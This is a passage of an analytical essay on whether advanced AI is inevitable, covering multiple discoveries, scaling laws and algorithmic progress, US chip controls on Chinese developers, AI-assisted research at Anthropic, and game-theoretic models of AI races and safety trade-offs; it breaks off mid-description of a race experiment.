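Even when all the parts are available, somebody has to put them together. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, combined an effect that physicists had known for over 30 years with a feedback circuit familiar to engineers. Charles Townes put the two together in 1951. The historian Joan Bromberg, whom Potter quotes, thinks it took so long because American physicists and engineers didn't yet know enough about each other's fields.

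### Separate civilisations

Most of these inventors read the same books and bought the same materials, so some of the duplication may come from what they had in common. Researchers who can't communicate provide a better test, and Clancy describes two such cases. During the First World War, scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell 85% from their prewar level, and the titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole fields that Americans had barely touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and nobody in America could help. After the Iron Curtain fell, he asked a Soviet mathematician, whose colleagues turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems.

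These cases show that a discovery can be within reach for decades without anyone making it, but not that either side missed the most important ones. When Soviet mathematics became available, neither the total number of mathematics papers nor their citations changed much, perhaps because each side had found the main results for itself or because those results had already reached the other side.

Barnett and colleagues rely on the much longer separation between the Aztecs and the Spanish. They note that, besides the street grids and armies, both peoples used the concept of zero, wove dyed cotton and built monumental stone structures. Writing appeared on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica. They compare these parallels to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately and have much the same design.

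Their comparison of the two peoples has the same weakness as the list of 148 discoveries, because it counts similarities and leaves out differences. It also offers few independent trials, because ideas could travel, however slowly, between Egypt, Mesopotamia and China. Most of the evidence not affected by such contact comes from the Americas.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago gives examples of societies whose technology developed differently. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but not on carts, even though the Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them over 60 miles long. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. However, no society had both wheeled toys and llamas, which lived thousands of kilometres further south. He adds that Greeks of the second century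 BC built a geared astronomical computer that nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century AD, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Societies in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state.

The wheel is Drago's best case, but it is stronger evidence against the adoption claim than against the research claim. Mesoamericans discovered the wheel but didn't use it for transport, so the same idea can occur to two societies and change only one of them. Concrete and the Greek computer are better evidence about research, because they show that knowledge can be lost for a very long time.

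A determinist could answer that people did eventually recover Roman concrete and that Mexico City now has wheeled vehicles. Drago calls this reply unfalsifiable, which is true if the claim doesn't say when a discovery will happen. A claim that allows delays as long as the Aztecs' doesn't help forecast AI.

Another possible answer is that the odd cases come from societies too unlike our own to count. Matthijs Maas calls this the "no true Scotland" argument. Maas, in *No True Scotland*, goes through five ways of deciding which societies count as technological civilisations and finds a problem with each:

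- If a civilisation is a society with monuments, roads and a standing army, it is circular to say that every civilisation developed them.
- If the test is lasting art, it favours people who built in stone. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, and lightning burned them down.
- If the test is how well a society treated its people, it excludes oppressive empires whose technology was important.
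- If the test is survival, it favours the winners, and peoples with less technology sometimes defeated or outlasted empires.
- If only the societies that led to the Industrial Revolution count, historians first have to agree on what caused it. Coal, population, printing and a culture of improvement would each pick out different societies.

Maas prefers to include many societies and weigh each case, while accepting that recent societies similar to ours can probably teach us more. That seems fair, and it means counting both the Aztecs' street grids and their lack of carts as evidence. But no one has yet counted how often separate societies made the same discoveries and how often they didn't. Unlike isolated civilisations, AI companies read the same papers, hire each other's staff and buy chips from the same few suppliers. We should therefore expect them to converge much more quickly, whatever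 the Aztecs show about isolated societies.

The tech tree survives these objections in a weaker form. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes the real history of technology as a directed acyclic graph, a set of arrows running from each invention to the ones that depend on it, with no loops. This puts lenses before telescopes. It doesn't fix the order of two inventions that don't depend on each other, so Drago can argue that researchers are free to develop defences against cyberattacks before the attacks. Clancy similarly thinks, in his 2022 essay *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, that policy can have a big effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but he suspects that the major ones will turn up eventually in some form.

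### How much one group matters

A simple model shows what duplication means for a group deciding whether to stay out of a race. Suppose k groups are pursuing the same discovery, each has a 20% yearly rate of success, and none of them affects the others. Their rates add up to 0.2k a year, and the expected wait is the inverse of that:

*Expected wait = 1/(0.2k) years*

If one group leaves, the wait becomes 1/(0.2(k − 1)) years, which is longer by 1/(0.2k(k − 1)).

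| Groups at work | Expected wait | Extra wait if one leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 years | 0.06 years |
| 5 | 1 year | 0.25 years |
| 3 | 1.67 years | 0.83 years |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 5 years | No discovery |

A group that stops working on a discovery can delay it by only three months if it was one of five groups, but by two and a half years if it was one of two, even though someone else will make the discovery in both cases. Which case is closer to AI depends on how many companies can afford to work at the frontier.

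The model assumes that the groups are independent, and often they are not. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both found ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after he got a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Without Goodyear, Hancock would have been slower too. Suppose that one of five groups publishes ideas the others rely on, and that its departure halves their rates to 10%. The wait rises from 1 year to 2.5, so the delay is 1.5 years instead of three months. The model can also overstate the delay. If the group's staff all join the other four and raise each one's rate to 25%, the wait is still one year.

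Groups can also depend on the same tool. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that two teams submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours apart in July 2026. The result concerns a way to encrypt a message so that a thief cannot split it into two copies that both become readable once the key is known. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, wrote one paper, and Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at the University of California, wrote the other. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same institute that month. Both teams then gave it to the same AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and credited the model with the core ideas.

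A list of multiple discoveries could include this case, but the two teams were hardly independent. If one team hadn't worked on the problem, the proof would have arrived at most three hours later, but without the model both teams would have lost their main source of ideas, and Ragavan had already tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed. As more researchers put the same questions to the same few models, near-simultaneous discoveries will become more common, and each will be weaker evidence of what would have happened without the model.

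### Who supplies the inputs

Ogburn and Thomas's question about the electric railway took railways and electric motors as given. Once both existed, many engineers could see how to combine them, and there is good evidence that one of them would have done so before long. The same is probably true of an important method in AI, provided that several well-equipped groups are looking for it. But somebody had already paid for the track and the motors. The inventors on these lists all had the means to try, so we can't infer from the lists whether anyone will provide the means next time.

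Even a simple invention can take a long time to appear if few people want it. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* attributes the late arrival of wheels on suitcases to a small market. By contrast, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one chip, in 1959, so its invention didn't depend on either man. The chips still needed customers, though, and a second inventor would not have supplied them. Drago points out that the American programme to land people on the Moon provided a stable early market.

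Drago makes the same argument about AI. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Wealthy donors promised OpenAI a billion dollars without expecting a return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which most of its staff did not expect to succeed, and the investment boom followed. Drago believes these decisions brought general intelligence decades closer. His evidence is that experts' forecasts of its arrival have become much shorter since 2020. That shows progress surprised the experts, but not how long it would have taken without those decisions. Someone else might well have found the transformer within a few years, since it was cheap to test and many people were working on the problem. But training the largest models built on it costs billions of dollars, so it depends on investors continuing to pay.

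## Would AI keep advancing without ever larger spending?

If every advance in AI requires a larger purchase of chips, AI will advance only while someone keeps spending more, and the research claim depends on the investment claim. If better methods can replace additional chips, AI could keep advancing on a fixed budget.

### What a scaling law predicts

Language models learn by predicting the next word in a large body of text, and researchers score their errors with a number called the loss. A scaling law relates the loss to the compute, data and model size used in training. For compute alone, assuming that developers choose the data and model size well, the usual form is:

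*L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)*

C is the compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). E is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as compute grows.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an α of 0.093 from training small models, with the floor E taken as 1.9. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.9, which is 2.0 above the floor. Ten times the compute multiplies the 2.0 by 10^(−0.093), or about 0.81, so the loss falls to 3.5. A hundred times the compute brings it to 3.2, and a thousand times to 2.95. Halving the part above the floor takes about 1,700 times as much compute. With the α of 0.154 that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 on different data, it takes about 90 times as much, so steady improvement still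 requires compute to keep multiplying.

A scaling law is a conditional forecast of the loss a model would reach with a given amount of compute. Nobody can use it to predict whether a company will buy that compute, or which tasks a model with a lower loss will be able to do. But it does make the purchase easier to justify. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes how a team at Anthropic applies the science of scaling to reduce uncertainty before the company uses the compute.

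### The GPT-4 example

Barnett and colleagues estimate that the compute for a GPT-4-level model became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. They publish no calculation for this estimate, so readers can't tell what "available" means. All the world's chips together might have been enough years before any one customer could have rented enough of them.

The amount of compute required also falls as methods improve. If it falls by a factor of three each year, a GPT-4-level model would have needed nine times as much compute in 2020 as in 2022. If 2020 was chosen as the year when chips could first supply the compute OpenAI used in 2022, that date is too early, because the methods of 2020 would have needed more. The true gap would then be shorter than two years, which strengthens the argument that invention comes quickly.

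But customers had already paid for those chips, so the example offers no evidence about what researchers would have achieved by 2022 if chip sales had stayed flat.

### How much comes from compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The fall can come from better data as well as better algorithms. An early 2026 essay in its newsletter gives a rough guess that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

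For comparison, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Multiplying this by the software figure of 10 gives 41-fold annual growth in "effective compute", the compute that developers would have needed to get the same results with the old methods. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 62% of that growth. If the true software figure is 2, its share is 33%, and if it is 50, the share is 73%. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar guess of perhaps 60% or 80% for algorithms.

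Slightly older estimates are lower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds gains of four- to fivefold a year using Meta's Llama models, with wide margins of error. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated gains of about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's essay also compares GPT-3 (2020) with gpt-oss-20b (2025), two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute. The newer model does much better on a standard test of knowledge, which implies gains of two- to fivefold a year.

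Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. If it doesn't, the figures are weaker evidence that researchers could make most of the progress without more chips.

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 8 compared with the LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer. Including published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, the total was still under 100, far short of 22,000.

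They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Epoch AI reads the results as showing a 6.3-fold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10¹⁶. When the results are extended to the training runs of 2023, the total saving in compute reaches 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that comes from two changes, the transformer and a 2022 rule that developers should increase a model's training data as fast as its size. So most of the progress that seemed to come from many new ideas may have come from running two ideas on more and more chips.

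This also explains why the measured rate of progress depends so heavily on the baseline. In one of their calculations, a series of ever larger transformers of a newer type becomes 63% more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient compared with an ordinary transformer.

The main weakness of the study is how far it extrapolates. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a hundred thousand times smaller than the 2023 runs that the study draws conclusions about. The study also leaves out everything since 2023, including models that reason at length before answering.

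Epoch AI's essay gives better data as a second explanation. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with other models, and one data supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. The essay notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, provides a partial check. It concerns the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The forecast was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) made up a sizeable part of compute spending and could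 no longer expand so cheaply. METR published a newer update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But budgets were still growing, so this doesn't settle what would happen without more money.

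### A fixed budget

If companies stopped raising their spending but chips kept doubling in performance per dollar every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, compute would grow about 1.4-fold a year instead of 4.1-fold. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a thousandfold under two accounts of software progress.

| Software progress | Compute grows 4.1-fold a year | Spending stays flat |
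|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year, whatever the scale | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 2.1-fold a year, 88% of it from scale | 3.2 years | 12 years |

The top row uses Epoch AI's best guess, and the bottom row uses the rate that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct for 2012 to 2023. In the bottom row, the gains from scale slow in proportion to the growth of compute. Both rows are illustrations, since nobody knows whether either pattern will continue.

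AI keeps advancing in both rows, so it doesn't strictly need ever larger spending. But with a flat budget, a forecast of AGI by 2030 might still come true if the top row is right, and probably wouldn't if the bottom row is. A flat budget would still be very large, since investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If investors withdrew, budgets would shrink, and chips might also improve more slowly, because AI companies' orders help pay for new designs.

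Spending may also be unable to keep growing at its recent rate. Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown, partly because most AI compute still belongs to or serves others. As their share rises, that source of growth runs out. Epoch AI argues that for scaling to continue, the whole build-out of AI compute would have to accelerate, which would require "dramatic economic changes".

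### Who can afford the frontier

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments, so the price of one training run understates the cost of competing. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined.

Few companies can keep up with that. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a combined index of benchmarks on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. OpenAI and Google are among the companies in between, so about three companies are at or near the frontier.

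In the simple model of independent groups, losing one of three equal competitors increases the expected wait by 50%. The real delay could be shorter. *On Inevitability* points out that the few people who can advance the frontier keep moving between the same companies, so if one closed, many of its researchers would probably join the others. Its chips might go to them as well.

Other developers are close behind. Many release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Tom's Hardware cites a September 2026 Mozilla estimate that these models were three to six months behind the frontier. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate of a gap of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could grow to nine months.

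A lag of six months on a tenth of the compute seems to support the research claim, but how strongly depends on how the followers keep up. *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that they probably don't invent better methods than the leaders, because the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Followers can also copy published ideas or train their models on the answers of a leader's stronger model, which is called distillation.

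Distillation works well unless the distilled model is very small. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses for each word) scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut compute severalfold, but not by the full tenfold.

Copying and distillation both depend on a leader's existing work. The six-month lag measures how quickly followers can repeat what a leader has just paid to do, so we can't infer from it how quickly they would advance if the leaders stopped spending. The lag is evidence against any plan that relies on one company keeping a capability to itself for long while the others continue.

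### The chip rule as a test

A new American rule may soon show what happens to a capable developer that loses access to advanced chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released controls on remote access to advanced computing, which took effect three days later. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that they apply to data centres anywhere in the world that provide computing power to companies headquartered in China. Suppliers need a licence to provide more than the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Earlier controls had restricted shipments of such chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad.

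Moonshot is unusually exposed to a loss of overseas computing because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about the middle of 2027. Computing capacity in China could not replace what it lost.

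Under the rule, Moonshot keeps its researchers and their knowledge. It is also still willing to pay for chips, since it had reportedly agreed to a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia before scrapping it. Moonshot still expects to release the model, but the interval between releases is expected to double, which suggests that ideas alone are not enough to keep releases on time.

The evidence so far is thin, because it comes from one unnamed person describing what Moonshot expects under a complete cut-off. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and that officials will decide case by case. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

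The test is also confounded, because American companies have made distillation harder at the same time. One source told Reuters that these safeguards had already slowed Moonshot, and another said they had helped delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards would hurt sooner, by affecting updates to existing models, while losing remote computing would have a major impact on the large training runs behind flagship models.

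Some developers may find substitutes. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around Huawei's chips. In November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times as large. If so, better methods have already replaced some of the missing compute.

Even a clear result would apply only to a follower whose rivals were still advancing. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models, now that Anthropic's and OpenAI's are harder to use. If every developer lost most of its chips, Moonshot would have fewer new models to learn from, so the slowdown could be greater than the company now expects.

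### Would AI researchers need less money?

Recursive self-improvement could change this dependence, because AI systems that do AI research could replace scarce researchers and might find ways to use less compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on a small team's 11-week study of how far such self-improvement had gone at one company.

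The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and saw no significant bottleneck ahead. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica adds that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

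Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Even if that is roughly right, progress did not speed up nearly as much. One reason may be that people overrate their own speed. Another is economic, since researchers need compute to test their ideas and can end up waiting for chips when they work faster.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to the 80% figure. METR had ruled out training compute, but companies also use compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. Allowing for that increase, Tadepalli puts AI's own share of the acceleration below 50%. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, so better data on how companies divide their compute would help to settle it. Anthropic's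 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making that division public.

Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*Software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45*

If AI multiplies research labour by 10 and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. To speed it up tenfold without more compute, labour would have to increase 66-fold.

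Under the same formula, a company with ten times the labour could keep its old pace of progress using only 6% of its old research compute. But each extra chip would add 3.5 times as much progress as before, so the company would have more reason to buy chips.

The 6% figure is probably too optimistic. AI systems that do research also need chips to run, and in the formula, labour can replace experiments almost without limit. If an idea shows its value only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect some do, more thinking can't replace the large experiment. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

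Epoch AI's essay examines whether better AI software could speed up its own improvement with little extra compute. If each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, then improvements in AI systems that do research lead to still faster improvements when r is above 1, but the process fades when r is below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. They should be revised upward because they assume software progress of only threefold a year, but also downward because they attribute to researchers gains that came from larger training runs. The essay leans against such runaway improvement but gives roughly a 15% chance to a software gain as extreme as 100,000-fold in one year.

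People still do work that the models can't. In tests for METR's November update, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The models did much better at work that a computer can check, such as coding. Choosing which experiments should get scarce compute takes the kind of judgement they lacked, although models have been improving so quickly that this may not last.

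If it doesn't last, the research claim will depend much less on a few gifted people. It will depend less on money only if companies accept the old pace of progress and let their chip budgets shrink, which companies with close rivals are unlikely to do.

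## Does competition force companies and states to build it?

The investment claim starts from the premise that close rivals make it risky for any one company to cut its chip budget. In its strongest form, the claim requires only that one company or state expects to gain by building advanced AI and that the others expect to lose if they let that rival build it alone, even if nobody wants advanced AI for its own sake.

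### How an option turns into pressure

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Allan Dafoe explains how this could work for technology in general. At first every group is free to ignore a new technology. Then one group uses it and gains an advantage, such as cheaper goods or better weapons, that lets it undersell, outspend or conquer its neighbours. The neighbours either adopt the technology too or gradually lose their resources to the group that did. In the end nearly everyone left uses the technology, including people who would have preferred that nobody did.

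Dafoe thinks competition leaves people free to make small choices according to their own tastes and ideas. But a way of life needs resources to last and spread, which exposes it to economic competition and, over longer periods, to war. He takes an example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain kept local power stations, which suited its ideas of local democracy, until the pressure of war made their cost excessive, and then it moved to a national grid. A society that was hard to reach could hold out much longer, as Japan did until Commodore Perry's steamships arrived in 1853.

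Wars are rare, so most of the pressure comes from people expecting them. Dafoe compares this to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers reject a bad wing without crashing a plane. Governments imagine losing a war and change their policies beforehand. This makes the mechanism hard to test, because a government that fears an attack nobody was planning behaves just like one whose fears are justified.

Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks warnings about losing ground to an adversary still influence domestic politics. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) finds that defence spending on autonomous systems is rising in several states, but leaves open whether this is an arms race or ordinary modernisation. It also notes that cheap drones in Ukraine have made massed armoured attacks ruinously expensive. If AI helps defenders more than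 attackers, a country that falls somewhat behind is in less danger and under less pressure to keep up.

Competition also better explains why groups must *use* a technology than why they must build it. A country that needs advanced AI could rent it from whoever has it, as most countries do with most technologies. Competition forces a country to build its own only if it can't trust the supplier. This is clearly true of China, since the United States already restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent, but less clearly true of a country like Canada.

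### Two centuries of rivalry

If competition between states pushes technology forward, technology should spread faster when many states are strong enough to threaten one another. *Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad 2021) tests this with data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. The data include more than 90,000 yearly observations of how fast per-person use of a technology grew in a country.

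To measure how evenly power was spread, they used an existing index of each state's share of the world's population, city population, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. They then calculated:

*Concentration = √[(Σsᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]*

Here sᵢ is the share that state *i* holds and n is the number of states. The result is 0 if every state has an equal share and 1 if a single state has everything. Over the period it varied between 0.22 and 0.42.

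A one-standard-deviation fall in concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with a rise of about 31% in the average annual growth of a technology's use, from 4.26% to 5.6%. Over 20 years, use would multiply by about 2.3 at the slower rate and by about 3 at the faster one.

Milner and Solstad also found that past changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. They accept that this shows an order in time rather than a cause. Their best evidence for the mechanism may be that the relationship became about 20% stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which do little to help a country resist an attack.

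The case study is Sweden, where parliament had refused for more than 25 years to pay for railways. Opponents complained about the cost and warned that trains would spread cholera. After the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament soon approved large public investments in railways. Swedes already knew that railways could move troops, but the war made defence urgent. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s the state was spending almost 15% of its revenue on building railways.

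This is good evidence that rivalry speeds up the spread of existing technologies, but it is much less informative about whether rivalry produces new ones. Milner and Solstad checked whether the twenty technologies had appeared when power was less concentrated, and found no relationship. Twenty inventions are too few to rule one out, but the result doesn't support the investment claim.

There are also far fewer than 90,000 independent tests, because all countries in a given year share the same world system. The largest rises in concentration came after major wars, so a few episodes may account for much of the pattern. But the pattern remained when the two researchers allowed for the Cold War and the five years after each world war.

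Rivalry made adoption about a third faster, which is a big effect but far from compulsion. Swedish politicians made their own choices about railways for a quarter of a century.

Milner and Solstad also suggest that a few dominant powers may find it easier to work together to hold a technology back. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but they cooperated to stop nuclear technology from spreading. Most of the leading AI developers are in two countries, so a similar arrangement is conceivable, although it would restrain everyone else first.

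### When racing pays and when it doesn't

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, shows why rivals might race even if they would all be better off waiting. Suppose two sides each decide whether to race for advanced AI or to wait. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both wait and 1 if both race. A side that waits while the other races gets 0. The argument depends on the payoff for racing while the other side waits.

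Suppose first that racing alone has a payoff of 4, because the winner gets a decisive lead. The table shows one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same.

| Racing alone pays 4 | The other side waits | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 3 | 0 |
| **You race** | 4 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 1 more by racing than by waiting, whatever the other side does. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had waited. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because even a side that is certain its rival will wait does better by racing.

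The two sides therefore need enforcement. If racing brought a penalty worth more than 1, such as sanctions or the loss of chip supplies, waiting would be the better choice in both columns. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than 2.

Repetition can sustain an agreement without an outside enforcer. Suppose the two sides face the same choice every year, and each will race for good once the other has done so. A side that breaks the agreement gets 4 that year and 1 every year after, instead of 3 every year. If the game continues for another year with probability δ, keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. But if racing alone for one year is enough to win permanently, the threat of retaliation deters neither side, because the loser has no chance to carry it out.

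Now suppose that racing alone pays only 2, because a rushed system might go badly wrong and the racer would share the damage.

| Racing alone pays 2 | The other side waits | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 3 | 0 |
| **You race** | 2 | 1 |

You do better by making the same choice as the other side, whether that is waiting or racing. It is stable for both sides to wait or for both to race, because neither gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or an assurance game, because each side lacks confidence in the other. If you think the other side will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 3p to you and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so waiting is better when p is above one half.

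In this case, inspections, shared data on large training runs or a believable public commitment might be enough without any punishment, if they raise each side's confidence above 50%.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because it is so dangerous that no state should want to race alone. It also argues that if a state believes its survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states could change its incentives enough to stop it from racing.

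Whether the danger is great enough to deter racing depends on what leaders believe about it. Suppose racing alone still brings 4 if all goes well, but carries a 15% chance of a disaster with a payoff of −D. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × D, or 3.4 − 0.15D. This is less than the 3 from mutual waiting once D is above about 2.7, so the loss can be smaller than the gain from success. If leaders put the chance at 1%, D has to be above 96. Two governments with the same interests can therefore be in different games because one listens to more worried scientists. If only one of them thinks that racing alone is best, it will race, and the other will do better by racing too.

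The 15% is the figure used by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They model two states, one ahead of the other, and find four possible situations:

- Both states fear disaster so much that each pauses whatever the other does.
- Both race, because each fears the other's lead more than it fears disaster. This is most likely when the two are almost level.
- Both would rather pause together than race together, but neither trusts the other to do it.
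- The leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The last of these doesn't appear in either table, since both treat the two sides as equals. It complicates the common proposal that a country should build a lead and then use it to slow down, because the country behind may see the pause as a chance to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and that this is becoming more plausible as fear of uncontrolled AI grows. Their model supports the first claim. For the second, they rely largely on open letters, surveys of researchers and opinion polls, which show what scientists and voters think rather than what governments do. Two of the team's seven members belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This doesn't affect the mathematics,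 but readers may want to choose their own value of D.

### How much safety rivals give up

Racing can also lead developers to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

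Unlike a single careful inventor, a team may also mind losing to a rival. A successful system is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled anyone is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it wins one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The team stops cutting safety when the gain and the loss balance, at se/μ = 1/n. That gives:

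*s = μ/(en), and a probability of disaster of 1 − μ/(en)*

If μ/(en) is above 1, the teams take every precaution and the risk is zero. The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model is useful for showing the direction of each effect. More teams and more hostility raise the risk, at least when teams don't know their own skill. A higher μ lowers the risk, because a team gains less from cutting corners when winning depends more on skill.

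Information can also increase the risk. With two teams and enmity of 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows exactly how skilled the other is, because a leader with a close rival takes more chances. This complicates the case for inspections. In a trust dilemma, each side needs to know whether the other is racing, but if both already are, learning that the race is close could make them more reckless.

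In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, no team has the option of staying out of the race. The model shows how a race could become dangerous once it has begun, so it can't be evidence that somebody must start one.

The same limit applies to a recent experiment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. Each unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it also raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. That chance was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

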